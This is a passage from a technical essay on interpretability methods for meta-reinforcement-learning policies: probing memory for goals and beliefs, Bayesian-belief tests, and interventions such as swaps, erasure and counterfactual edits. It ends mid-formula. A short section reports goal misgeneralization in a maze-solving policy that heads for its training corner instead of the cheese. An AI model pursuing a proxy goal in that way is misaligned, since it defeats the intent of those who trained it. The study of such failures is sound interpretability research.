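A memory that recorded the goal when the agent found it, but not the cells the agent had found empty, would still allow 48% accuracy. The researcher can distinguish it much more clearly from a memory that also tracks empty cells by scoring only the unfinished searches, in bits. The remaining uncertainty is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits if the memory rules out the empty cells and log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits if it does not. Even then, if the agent always searches in the same order, its position reveals which cells are empty, so the recordings should include searches along varied, scripted paths.

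### Separating the goal from the heading

One of Wang and colleagues' tasks separates belief from movement. A target appeared on the left or the right, and the network had to look at it. Only one side was rewarded at a time, and the rewarded side switched occasionally, but the correct action was always to look at the target. Over 1,200 test episodes, the LSTM's activations at the start of each trial, before the target appeared, clustered by which side was currently rewarded. After a switch, they moved to the other cluster by the next trial. The upcoming action cannot explain this, because it did not depend on which side was rewarded.

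This information was useful to the network even though its actions did not require it. As part of its training method, the network also estimated future reward, and that estimate depends on which side is rewarded. A probe can therefore find an accurate belief about rewards that serves only the network's value estimate.

Researchers can build a similar separation into navigation tasks. A wall can force an agent to start by moving right to reach a goal on the left, so a probe that reads the agent's heading instead of its goal will put the goal on the wrong side. Recording in a corridor that leads to all the possible goals also helps, because the best next move there is the same for every goal. The matched-state control for friction works here too.

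In *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025) infer the task from past states and rewards, without actions. They also argue against training the inference network on the policy's reward, because its task representation would then become entangled with what the policy currently does. But leaving out actions does not remove all information about the agent's behavior. The states still show where the agent went, and in a deterministic gridworld the action can usually be inferred from two successive cells. Leaving out actions also makes dynamics harder to infer, since a box may slide a long way because the floor is slippery or because the robot pushed hard.

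Some probes target the agent's future movement. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained DeepMind agents to play Capture the Flag in a 3D video game. They fitted linear probes to the recurrent state for 200 yes-or-no features on 4.5 million game situations, with no episode split between training and test data. The features came from 40 questions about the past, present and future, including whether the agent would soon be in the opponent's base. A successful probe for that feature shows that the memory contains information that predicts where the agent will go, but it doesn't show why the agent is going there.

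The probed features also included the state of the game. The probe detected when both flags were lying away from their bases with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for a weaker agent trained by self-play. The screen shows flag status, however, so the current image might account for part of the 0.91. The gap between the agents is also hard to interpret if each played its own games, because the stronger agent may have seen more of what happened to the flags.

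Probing for another agent's goal raises the same problem, because the other agent's heading is often visible. The XLand agents do not receive the goals of other players. In one test, another player wanted to stay close to the agent, and the agent could have earned reward by leading that player to a particular floor. It did so only after 100 million more steps of training on the task. The researchers attribute the earlier failure to the agent not experimenting with the other player's behaviour. If they are right, its memory is unlikely to have contained that player's goal. To probe for such a goal, a researcher could let the other player take one branch of a fork, hide that player from view, and record the agent's memory a few seconds later.

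### Varying reward and dynamics separately

A policy may have to infer both the goal and the dynamics, and a probe trained for one may partly read the other. Suppose a robot pushes a box to one of eight unmarked spots, only one of which gives a reward, across a floor with one of eight friction levels. Training draws the spot and the friction independently. The researcher then makes two sets of recordings from new episodes:

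1. In the reward set, the rewarded spot varies and the friction stays at a medium level.
2. In the dynamics set, the friction varies and the rewarded spot stays the same.

The researcher trains a goal probe on the reward set and a friction probe on the dynamics set, checks that each works on held-out episodes from its own set, and then applies it to the other set. The goal probe should predict the same spot whatever the friction, and the friction probe should predict medium friction wherever the rewarded spot is. If the friction estimate rises when the rewarded spot is far away, the probe is probably detecting something like the length of the push. R² is undefined in this second test because the true value never changes, so the researcher should report how much the predictions vary and how much of that variation the other parameter explains.

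A probe's failure on this test may not mean that the memory tangles goal and friction together. The goal probe was trained only at medium friction, so training did not discourage it from using activations that also depend on friction. The next step is to record all 64 combinations, train both probes on 48 of them and test on the other 16, with every spot and every friction level included in training. If the new probes work on the unseen combinations, the memory holds the two quantities in a form that a probe can separate.

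Even with the crossed design, a goal probe could pass every test above by reading only the robot's heading, which depends on the goal and much less on the friction. To rule this out, the researcher has to combine the design with forced detours or matched states.

Zintgraf and colleagues' model would suit this kind of test because it predicts rewards and next states with separate components that share one task representation. If only the goal changed, the predicted next states should stay the same. But their simulated robot tasks change either the reward or the robot's physical parameters, never both, so the results don't show whether the representation separates the two. In two of these tasks, the goal is the direction the robot should run, which a probe could read from the robot's velocity.

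### When goal and layout always go together

The crossed design requires a policy that trained with the goal and the dynamics varying independently. Suppose the policy instead trained in two mazes, with the reward always at the north end of maze A and the south end of maze B. A goal probe fitted to memory recordings from these mazes will be right every time, even if the memory encodes only which maze the agent is in. To test whether the memory also encodes the goal, the researcher moves the reward to the south end of maze A and the north end of maze B, lets the agent find it once in each maze, and applies the same probe.

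| Maze and reward | In training? | Goal probe, if memory holds only the layout | Goal probe, if memory holds only where reward arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, north | Yes | North (right) | North (right) |
| B, south | Yes | South (right) | South (right) |
| A, south | No | North (wrong) | South (right) |
| B, north | No | South (wrong) | North (right) |

If the memory holds both the maze's identity and the goal's location, the probe could have learned equally well from either, and its score on the new pairings of maze and goal depends on how it happened to weight them. Fitting a new probe to all four pairings would show whether the memory contains the goal separately from the maze. But if that probe failed, the result would apply only to this policy. Training did not require the policy to remember where it found the reward, because recognizing the maze was enough. The same network might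 have learned to remember the location if training had mixed the pairings.

### The maze agent's goal channels

The best-known study of a goal inside a trained policy, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), involves a confound of this type. It examines a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When it was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a policy remains competent outside its training environments but pursues the wrong goal. The network chooses each move from an image of the whole maze, so the observation includes the cheese's position, and only the tendency to pursue the cheese or the corner is fixed in the weights.

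Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. Always predicting that the policy would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression on three distances, including the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The goal the policy pursues therefore depends partly on the maze.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid. The researchers inspected these channels and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels with activations from another maze and checked the most probable move at the fork. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the policy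 mainly through the cheese's position, though the 11% suggests that they also carry other information.

They could also redirect the policy without using activations from another maze. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to +5.5 often made the agent walk towards the corresponding place. To measure the effect for every square in the maze, they took the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities of taking each correct step on the direct path there. On 13 × 13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, not success rates, so at 0.647 the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating only about 1.3% of the time. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track it. The edits worked less well for squares far from the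 route to the top-right corner.

### Proxy goals outside training

A probe for the cheese's position would probably work well on this network, but it would not reveal whether the policy was going there. The researchers replaced the activations of the cheese channels with ones from a maze where the cheese was far from the top-right corner. In their example, the policy ignored that location. The network represented the location, but its tendency to go to the corner was stronger.

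They also found evidence that the two tendencies are partly separate. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without the cheese, and subtracting it made the policy less likely to choose the cheese at the fork. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner made the policy more likely to go there. Doing both at once produced both effects. But adding the cheese vector did not increase cheese-seeking, and subtracting the corner vector did not reduce corner-seeking, so neither vector can simply be added or subtracted to control how strongly the policy pursues a goal.

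An adaptive policy with an inferred goal could go wrong in similar ways. Suppose that during training the reward was always in a room with a green door, but the room's position varied. A researcher then puts the reward in a room with a red door, lets the agent find it and returns the agent to the start. If a probe for the reward's location points to the red door but the agent walks to the green one, the memory has recorded the reward's location correctly and the policy is pursuing a proxy. If the probe points to the green door, the memory may hold the green door's position instead of the reward's, or it may have failed to update in an unfamiliar situation. Zintgraf and colleagues warn of both risks in their own method, because outside the training distribution the inference can be wrong and the policy may be unable to interpret an unfamiliar belief.

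The reward and the green door were always in the same place in the training environments, so a perfect score on recordings from those environments would be compatible with either goal.

A probe also tests only for goals that the researcher thought to label. Arghal and colleagues placed a key that opened nothing in some of their gridworlds, and the language model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the model's non-optimal moves, 75% brought it closer to the key, though it made few non-optimal moves and some would do that by chance. When two routes to the goal were equally short and the key lay on one of them, the model collected it in 67.3% of runs. In all of these runs, a probe for the goal square would correctly decode the square named in the prompt but reveal nothing about the key.

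## Testing whether the memory behaves like a Bayesian belief

A probe can predict friction well whether the policy's memory contains a belief, a single running guess or a raw record of recent movements.

### What a belief has to do

A two-armed bandit separates these cases. Suppose each of two levers has a hidden payout rate, which each episode draws uniformly between 0 and 1. After s wins and f losses on a lever, the expected payout rate is

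(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The wins and losses on each lever, four counts in all, are a sufficient statistic for the payout rates. In the earlier bandit with only two possible tasks, a single running total was enough, but here the rates can take any value, so all four counts are needed.

A belief has to express uncertainty. A lever with one win and one loss has the same expected payout, 0.5, as a lever with ten wins and ten losses, but the standard deviation of the belief is 0.22 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The first lever is more worth trying early in an episode because it could turn out to be much better. A probe for the payout rate would correctly return 0.5 for both, so it can't show whether the memory records the difference in uncertainty.

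A belief also has to change by the right amount after each observation. One more win raises the expected payout from 0.5 to 0.6 for the less tested lever, but only to 0.52 for the other. A memory that held only the number 0.5 would not be enough to determine the correct change.

Finally, a belief has to be the same after histories that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. If a lever's payout rate never changes, the order of wins and losses is irrelevant, so "win, loss, win" and "loss, win, win" lead to the same belief. Order matters if the lever instead has a good state that pays out 90% of the time and a bad state that pays out 10% of the time, with a 10% chance of switching between them at each step. The probability that the lever was in its good state on the latest pull is then 0.34 after a win followed by a loss and 0.66 after a loss followed by a win, so a memory that ignored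 the order would be wrong.

### Simulating one agent with another

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested these properties together by treating the trained network and an ideal Bayesian agent as state machines. A state machine has an internal state, which each input changes and which determines the output. For the ideal bandit agent, the state is the four counts, an input is a pull with its result, and the output is the next pull. Machine M simulates machine N if a function φ from N's states to M's states meets two conditions:

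- Transitions: if an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′).
- Outputs: M in state φ(s) produces the same output as N in state s.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent. Real networks can only meet these conditions approximately, so the researchers measured how far they were from doing so:

1. They fed identical inputs to an LSTM and the ideal agent and recorded the states of both. In the bandits, the trained LSTM chose the pulls.
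2. They reduced the LSTM's state (512 numbers in the bandits) to the few directions in which it varied most, using as many directions as the ideal agent's state has numbers.
3. They trained a small nonlinear network to map one machine's states to the other's, and measured the error on 500 new episodes.
4. They put each mapped state into the other machine and compared its output with the original machine's output.

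If the mapped states match at every step of an episode, the transition condition holds along that episode, so the error in step 3 is enough to check it.

The map from the LSTM's state to the ideal agent's state is a nonlinear probe whose target is the belief's sufficient statistic. The reverse map tests whether the belief determines the memory. It fails if the LSTM ends up in different states after win-loss-win and loss-win-win, because both sequences have the same counts of wins and losses, and a function can't return two values for the same input.

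Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten tasks involved predicting the next item in a random sequence, and four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agent, and in the illustrative examples they stayed close to it even when episodes ran to 30 steps.

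The map from the LSTM to the ideal agent worked well for both states and outputs. In the reverse direction, the mapped states were usually close to the LSTM's real ones, but the outputs often differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs store more information than they need. Heads, tails, heads may produce a different state from tails, heads, heads, since training doesn't reward the network for merging the two.

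The procedure may also contribute to the failure. The ideal agent's state determines only two to four directions in the LSTM's memory, and the researchers set the others to their average values. After training, these other directions accounted for 3% to 12% of the variance, depending on the task, and they may affect the output. That would explain why the outputs differed even when the mapped states were close. To measure this effect, a researcher could keep the LSTM's own values in the main directions, set the rest to their averages, and check how much the output changes.

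The output comparison is needed because, in the bandits, the error in the mapped states was often no larger for untrained LSTMs than for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large random recurrent network gives nearly every history its own state. The mapping network can then compute the counts from that state.

### Information about the belief during training

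Lambrechts and colleagues trained five types of recurrent network to estimate the future reward from each action. As training progressed, they used MINE to estimate the mutual information between each network's memory (its hidden state) and the exact or approximate belief. They measured information about the belief itself, including its uncertainty, rather than about the true value of the hidden quantity.

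One group of tasks used a T-shaped maze with a corridor of 50 or 100 cells. The agent's first observation shows whether the treasure is up or down at the far end, and the cells in between all look alike. In a stochastic version, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time, so it loses track of its position. In the other group, called Mountain Hike, the agent crosses a landscape and receives only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder variant, it doesn't know which way it is facing at the start. Lambrechts and colleagues computed the belief exactly for the mazes and represented it for the hikes by a set of samples, which the MINE network took as input.

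The agent's return generally rose along with the information its memory held about the belief. In the 50-cell maze, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits, close to the maximum of 6.67 bits for 102 equally likely states. No network with less than 5 bits reached the highest possible return.

The 102 states consist of 51 positions in each of two mazes, so only one of the 6.67 bits is about the treasure. A memory that tracked position perfectly but had lost the treasure's location could reach 5.67 bits, more than some successful networks needed. The total therefore doesn't show whether the memory contains the treasure's location, which matters most for the reward and would need a separate estimate. Position makes no difference to the best action in the corridor, but it affects how soon the reward arrives, which these networks learned to predict. The deterministic maze also can't test whether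 the memory represents uncertainty, because the ideal agent is always certain of its state. The stochastic maze is a better test, and the best policies there had at least 4.5 bits.

To test whether the networks kept information they did not need, the researchers added one or four randomly drifting variables that had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them. They report that information about the relevant part of the belief rose during training, while information about the irrelevant variables fell. In the GRU, a common type of recurrent network, both trends continued in the maze long after the policy had become optimal. With four irrelevant variables, the GRU's memory still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because they had much more entropy.

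One type of network, the bistable recurrent cell, did not follow this pattern in the maze. Even with only one irrelevant variable, it kept its information about that variable. When there were four irrelevant variables, it gained no information about the relevant part of the belief and performed poorly.

A better policy visits different places, which changes how much there is to know and could raise the information estimate by itself. Lambrechts and colleagues checked for this by testing the GRU on histories from noisier policies, including a completely random one that stays the same throughout training. The estimate still rose during training, so the improvement must have come partly from the memory. It was lower for noisier policies.

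Mutual information can't distinguish a belief from a complete record of the past, because the record also contains all the information in the belief. The trained memories lost irrelevant information, so they were not complete records. But a memory could discard the drifting variables and still store more than the belief, such as the order of wins and losses on a lever.

### Optimal behaviour with a poor belief state

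*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) applied the simulation test to two kinds of recurrent agent. One, called the plain agent in the table below, trained only on reward. The predictive agent had the same layers, but its recurrent network trained only to predict the next observation and reward. In both, the recurrent network fed a narrow bottleneck layer, from which the rest of the policy chose actions. The test used histories generated by the Bayes-optimal agent.

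They chose six classes of task in which they could compute the ideal belief:

- Two-armed bandit: the payout rates stay fixed, as in the opening example.
- Dynamic bandit: the levers change state during the episode. One version uses the 90% and 10% payout rates above.
- Stationary Tiger: one of two doors hides a tiger, which costs 100 points, and the other hides a treasure worth 10. Listening costs 1 point and indicates the right side 80% or 70% of the time.
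- Dynamic Tiger: the tiger also has a 10% chance of switching doors at each step.
- Oracle bandit: one of ten levers pays 5 and the rest pay 1. An eleventh lever pays one tenth of the winning lever's number, so it is a poor choice for immediate reward but reveals where the best reward is.
- Latent goal cart: the agent sets the speed of a cart on a track, with a hidden goal at either +1 or −1. It observes its position and a noisy reward that depends on its distance from the goal.

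In the cart task, both goals are equally far from the centre of the track, so a reward received there gives no information about the goal. At position x, the distances to the two goals differ by 2|x|, so a reward gives more information the farther the cart is from the centre.

The table gives the average errors in the mapped states for the bottleneck layer, in hundredths. The dynamic bandit results are for the version with 90% and 10% payout rates, and the Tiger results are for the versions with 80% accuracy.

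| Task | Belief from memory: plain / predictive | Memory from belief: plain / predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 / 1.77 | 5.38 / 0.81 |
| Dynamic bandit | 0.19 / 0.21 | 2.38 / 1.09 |
| Stationary Tiger | 0.08 / 0.31 | 8.04 / 2.92 |
| Dynamic Tiger | 0.04 / 0.10 | 6.27 / 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 / 0.08 | 51.29 / 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 / 0.24 | 30.51 / 13.16 |

Both agents came close to the optimal return in most tasks, but the plain agent's memory was always harder to predict from the belief than the predictive agent's. In the dynamic bandit and Tiger tasks, however, the belief was about as easy to decode from the plain agent's memory as from the predictive agent's, or easier. The plain agent's bottleneck contained the belief along with information that the belief does not determine, so probing only for the belief would have missed the problem in these tasks.

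The errors in the last column are in the units of each network's own activations, so a network can have larger errors just because its activations are larger. Mikulik and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the states to have the same variance in every direction. Comparing differently trained networks requires either rescaling the states this way or expressing the error as a share of the variance.

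Kuo and colleagues also tested the recurrent layer before the bottleneck, where both agents' memory was hard to predict from the belief. In the two-armed bandit, the error was larger for the predictive agent (21.4) than for the plain one (11.4). The extra training therefore produced a compact belief in the layer the policy reads, but did not make the whole memory compact. A study that probed only the recurrent layer could have concluded that the plain agent was closer to the ideal.

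The plain agent fell short in two tasks. In the oracle bandit, it learned to pull the informative lever first but did not use the result consistently. In the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy, only the predictive agent came close to the optimal return.

Kuo and colleagues removed or changed parts of the predictive agent to find out what helped. A penalty on how far the network's estimate moves from its previous value at each step had mixed effects. In the oracle bandit, removing it raised the output error from 3.3 to 59.3 when the network ran on states mapped from the belief. For the cart agent, removing it reduced the error in predicting the memory from the belief, which fell from 13.2 to 3.2. Letting the reward train the recurrent network as well brought no consistent improvement, and they credit most of the gain to prediction.

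A related method exists for transformers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next hidden state. It defines a belief state as any summary b of the sequence so far that satisfies

E[f(future) | b] = E[f(future) | full history]

for every bounded function f of the future tokens. The full history satisfies this definition too, so meeting it does not show that a network has discarded anything.

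Kuo and colleagues argue that better belief states help agents generalize. They trained both agents on the dynamic Tiger task with 70% accuracy and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's return was −15.9, compared with −25.6 for the plain agent. But the plain agent was already worse in training, which alone may explain its lower return in the test. Comparing agents with equal training returns would more fairly test whether the belief state causes the difference.

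### Tests that need only the actions

All of these methods require access to the network's activations and a known ideal belief. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen and colleagues used only the probabilities that a transformer assigns to its actions. They tested small Decision-Pretrained Transformers on bandits with five or ten levers. These transformers learn to predict the best action from a context of past interactions.

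They asked whether the transformers act like posterior samplers, of which Thompson sampling is the standard example for bandits. For any posterior sampler, the probability of action a after a context D has the form

π(a | D) = ∫ K(a | θ) p(θ | D) dθ,

where p(θ | D) is the belief and K is a fixed rule that links actions to parameter values. This form has two consequences that a researcher can test.

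The first is invariance, which means that contexts with the same sufficient statistic must lead to the same action probabilities. Chen and colleagues sorted each context by reward, from lowest to highest, which leaves each lever's number of pulls and total reward unchanged. Where rewards were continuous, they also replaced each lever's rewards with their average plus random noise that summed to zero. They compared the action probabilities before and after these changes for 5,000 contexts.

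The second is the martingale property: the average of the future action probabilities, over futures that the model itself predicts, must equal the current probabilities. The expected payout of a lever works the same way. After two wins and one loss, it is 0.6. Another win would raise it to 0.67 and a loss would lower it to 0.5, and the average, weighted by how likely each is, is

0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

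If an agent expects to be more optimistic about the lever tomorrow, it should already be more optimistic today. For a posterior sampler, the current probability of an action is the expected value of K(a | θ) under its belief. Updating the belief on each possible piece of evidence and averaging the resulting action probabilities, weighted by how likely the model considers that evidence, gives the current probability.

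The original transformer predicts actions but not rewards, so it can't generate its own future trajectories. Chen and colleagues therefore built two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ predicts the best action and its reward, while GDPT predicts the next action and reward in trajectories produced by Thompson sampling.

All three models failed every invariance test. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two, where the p-values were 0.099 and 0.094. Yet GDPT's losses in bandits with normally distributed rewards were close to those of Thompson sampling. Its action probabilities still differed from Thompson sampling's.

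Sensitivity to order does not explain all of these failures. When the researchers changed the architecture of DPT and DPT′ so that order could not matter, both models passed the sorting test automatically. They still failed when the rewards were replaced, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

The failures are easy to overinterpret. Most of the p-values are tiny, many below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but a p-value depends on the number of contexts as well as the size of the effect. With 5,000 contexts, an average shift only a tenth as large as its standard deviation would give a p-value of about 10⁻¹². The test can also miss large differences that point in opposite directions in different contexts and cancel out. Reporting the average absolute change in the action probabilities would solve both problems.

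The altered contexts are also unlike those in training. Rewards that rise steadily throughout a context almost never occur by chance, and the noise in the replacement test had a standard deviation of about 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the real rewards. An ideal agent would ignore these differences, but a network can respond strangely to unfamiliar inputs even if it is nearly Bayesian on ordinary ones. Random reshuffling would keep the contexts typical. Chen and colleagues avoided it because the average difference would be zero by symmetry, but the average absolute difference would not have this problem.

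DPT′ may also have failed the martingale test because it learned to predict the reward of the best lever, not of whichever lever the agent pulls. Before any evidence, the average payout rate of five levers is 0.5, but the average for the best of the five is 0.83. The futures DPT′ generates would therefore contain rewards that are too high, so even a perfectly trained version could fail. GDPT's failures are stronger evidence that the memory is not Bayesian, because GDPT learned to predict what happens next. However, the researchers used only one starting context for each combination of bandit, context source and context length.

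An agent with a perfect belief can also fail the martingale test if it is not a posterior sampler. Suppose lever A has two wins and one loss, lever B has six wins and five losses, and the agent always pulls the lever with the higher expected payout. Lever A's expected payout is 0.60 and lever B's is 0.54, so the agent pulls A with probability 1. If A loses, its expected payout falls to 0.50 and the agent switches to B. The expected probability of pulling A at the next step is therefore 0.6, not 1. The test suits models that learned from Thompson sampling or from labels of the best action. It is inappropriate for the LSTMs that Mikulik and colleagues trained on reward, because their ideal counterpart chooses levers deterministically.

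Chen and colleagues adapted the martingale test from a 2024 study by Falck, Wang and Holmes, who found that language models including GPT-4 and Llama-2 violated the martingale property on synthetic tasks.

### Same actions from different memories

If a policy fails the invariance test on ordinary contexts, its actions depend on something besides the belief. The memory may still contain the correct belief, and a later layer may add the error. Passing the test does not show that the memory contains a belief. The table shows how four hypothetical bandit agents would perform on the invariance test and on the two directions of the simulation test.

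| Agent | Belief decodable from memory? | Memory predictable from belief? | Actions unchanged by reordering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the four counts and acts on them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stores every pull in order and counts them before each action | Yes | No | Yes |
| Stores only each lever's average payout and pulls the higher | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stores the counts and the last result, and repeats any lever that has just won | Yes | No | No |

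The first three agents all pass the invariance test, but only the first has a memory equivalent to a belief. The second agent's memory is like a transformer's full context, which would always fail the simulation test in one direction, so for a transformer the test should use only the token from which the network computes its action. The third agent ignores uncertainty, which a researcher can detect from its behaviour by giving it two levers with equal averages but very different numbers of pulls.

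The output comparison by Mikulik and colleagues also tests, to some extent, whether the network uses the belief, because they run the network on a memory state computed from the counts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a more direct test on transformers that process sequences from interacting agents. Replacing the representation of one belief with a counterfactual one steered that belief separately from the others.

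## Testing whether the policy uses what the probe decodes

A policy's memory can contain an accurate estimate that has no effect on what the policy does. Suppose a robot hand lifts objects between two fingers, and its memory has one unit that tracks friction and another that tracks mass. Linear probes read both perfectly. To hold an object of mass m with friction μ, each finger has to press with a force of at least mg/2μ. This policy, however, has learned to grip every object as hard as the heaviest one in training would need. That object weighs 1 kg, so with g rounded to 10 m/s² the force is

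F = 5/μ̂ newtons,

where μ̂ is the friction estimate in memory. The mass estimate may be there only because the network used it during training to predict future reward.

Suppose the hand holds a 0.3 kg object with friction 0.25, and the training averages are 0.5 for friction and 0.6 kg for mass.

| Change to the memory | Friction estimate | Mass estimate | Grip force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.3 kg | 20 N |
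| Replace the mass estimate with the average | 0.25 | 0.6 kg | 20 N |
| Replace the friction estimate with the average | 0.5 | 0.3 kg | 10 N |
| Write in a friction of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 kg | 6.25 N |

The policy uses its friction estimate and ignores its mass estimate, although the probe decodes both equally well. The light object needs only 6 N, so the hand would hold it in all four cases. A researcher who only counted dropped objects would wrongly conclude that neither estimate matters, so these tests should measure the actions as well as the success rate. The result for mass also applies only to gripping, and the policy might still use its mass estimate to decide how hard to throw the object later.

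### Resetting the memory

The crudest intervention resets the whole memory to its starting value partway through an episode. If the policy relies on its memory, its behaviour should get worse and then recover as it gathers new evidence. Akkaya and colleagues saw this when they reset the LSTM controlling OpenAI's robot hand. If nothing changes, the policy is not using its memory at that point, even if a probe can decode beliefs from it. If behaviour does get worse, the test does not show which content mattered, because the reset erases everything at once.

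*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) describes two versions of this test. In the first, the researchers set the controller's memory to zero before every action in 21 episodes. In the second, they took 252 states from undisturbed episodes, recomputed the action after substitutions such as a zeroed memory or a blank depth image, and measured the largest change in any component of the action. Since the robot never carried out the recomputed actions, the second version measures the immediate effect of the memory and excludes the consequences of a stumble.

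Resets are more informative when combined with probes. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) includes a task in which a robot has to intercept a target that disappears from view. Probes for the target's motion use activations from 0.6 seconds into the episode, when the target is already hidden and the robot has not yet moved. If the motion can be decoded from the memory but not from the current image, and a reset at that moment makes the robot miss, the policy probably relies on its memory of the target.

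### Swapping memories between environments

A swap replaces the policy's estimate with a different one that the policy formed itself:

1. Run the policy in a low-friction and a high-friction environment that are otherwise identical, until a probe can read the friction in both.
2. Set both simulators to the same positions and velocities.
3. Exchange the memories. For an LSTM, this means both the hidden state and the cell state.
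4. Record the next action in each environment, then let the policy continue.

If the policy uses its friction estimate, the hand holding the slippery object should grip as lightly after the swap as it would grip a rough one. But the swap also exchanges everything else in the memory, such as the phase of the movement. Swapping memories between two episodes with the same friction shows how much these other contents matter, and swapping between episodes with different friction should have a clearly larger effect.

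Akkaya and colleagues came close to this test when they changed the physics but kept the hand's memory, which was then out of date. The memory transplant between blind navigation agents was similar, but the second agent had been trained to use inherited memories, so the experiment tested what the memory contained, not how the first agent used it.

In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) used swaps to find a difference that probing had not shown. They studied a puzzle-solving network that repeatedly updates two internal states, one slow and one fast. It is not an adaptive policy, but it has a recurrent memory that researchers can edit. On mazes, probes predicted whether the network's answer was a valid path almost equally well from the slow state (96%) and the fast one (92%). They then replaced one state at a time with the corresponding state from a different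 maze. From the fourth step on, replacing the fast state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the last step.

On Sudoku, inserting the slow state from another puzzle shifted the network's answer towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the digits given in the original. A drop in performance shows that the network needs the right state, but this shift is better evidence of what the state contains.

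### Erasing a single estimate

Erasure removes the information about one parameter and tries to leave the rest of the memory alone. Elazar and colleagues introduced this test for language models in 2021 as amnesic probing. The simplest version removes the part of the memory that lies along the probe's weight vector w:

m′ = m − (m·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length one. If the policy uses the parameter, its actions should become less appropriate to the environment.

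Removing one direction is rarely enough, because other units usually correlate with the parameter too and a new probe can learn to read those. An older method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), therefore trains a new probe after each removal and removes its direction as well. *LEACE* (2023) repeats an amnesic probing experiment on the language model BERT, with a word's part of speech as the target. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed hundreds of dimensions, but a probe could still beat the majority-class baseline. With so many dimensions removed, it is hard to attribute any damage to the loss of part-of-speech information.

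LEACE makes the smallest change, on average, that leaves every linear probe unable to do better than a constant guess. For a single numerical parameter θ, the edit is

m′ = m − k · (θ̂ − θ̄) / Var(θ̂),

where θ̂ is the best linear prediction of θ from the memory, θ̄ is its average, and k lists the covariance of each unit with θ. In the example of the gripping hand, erasing friction sets that unit to 0.5 and leaves the mass unit unchanged, provided that friction and mass were independent in the recordings.

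If heavy objects tended to be rough, erasing mass would also change the friction unit, because friction would help predict mass. The grip force would then change, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the policy uses its mass estimate. The researcher can prevent this by drawing the parameters independently when recording the memories. LEACE only prevents linear probes from recovering the parameter, so the researcher should also train a nonlinear probe on the erased memories to check whether later layers could still recover it.

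Erasure needs controls because any damage to the memory can harm the policy. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) uses two. The first removes random directions, which should do less harm than erasing the property. The second gives the model the true value of the erased property as an extra input, which should restore its performance. In two of three cases, removing random directions did more harm than INLP, so the INLP results provided little evidence about the property. Random removal did not do more harm than LEACE or mean projection, a simpler method.

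Rodrigues and Kang applied the random-direction control to their puzzle network. Their probes detected with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule. Removing the probe's direction affected the network's answers about as little as removing random directions, although zeroing the whole slow state at every step reduced per-cell accuracy by 19 percentage points. They conclude that the network does not depend on the directions their probes found. The network may still use information about rule violations, because a 512-number state may still encode them after losing one direction. Training a new probe after the removal would test whether the state still encodes them.

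Erasure also has little effect when the true value is close to the average, because the erased memory is then almost correct, so the test environments should have extreme values of the parameter.

### Writing in a counterfactual value

The strongest test changes the estimate to a chosen value θ* and checks whether the policy acts as it would in an environment that truly has this value. For a linear probe θ̂ = w·m + c, the smallest edit that makes the probe read θ* is

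m′ = m + (θ* − θ̂) · w / ‖w‖².

This edit may change the wrong units. Suppose one unit holds the friction estimate plus the speed of the fingers, and another holds the speed alone. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so an edit along w also changes the stored speed. Moving the memory along k, the covariances from the LEACE formula, avoids this:

m′ = m + (θ* − θ̂) · k / Var(θ̂).

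Both edits make the probe output θ*, but the second changes only the unit that varies with friction. If the two edits lead to different actions, at least one has changed something besides the estimate.

To find out what the right action would be, the researcher runs the policy in an environment with friction θ*, puts the object in the same physical state and records the action. The effect of the edit is then

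score = (a_edited − a_original) / (a_target − a_original),

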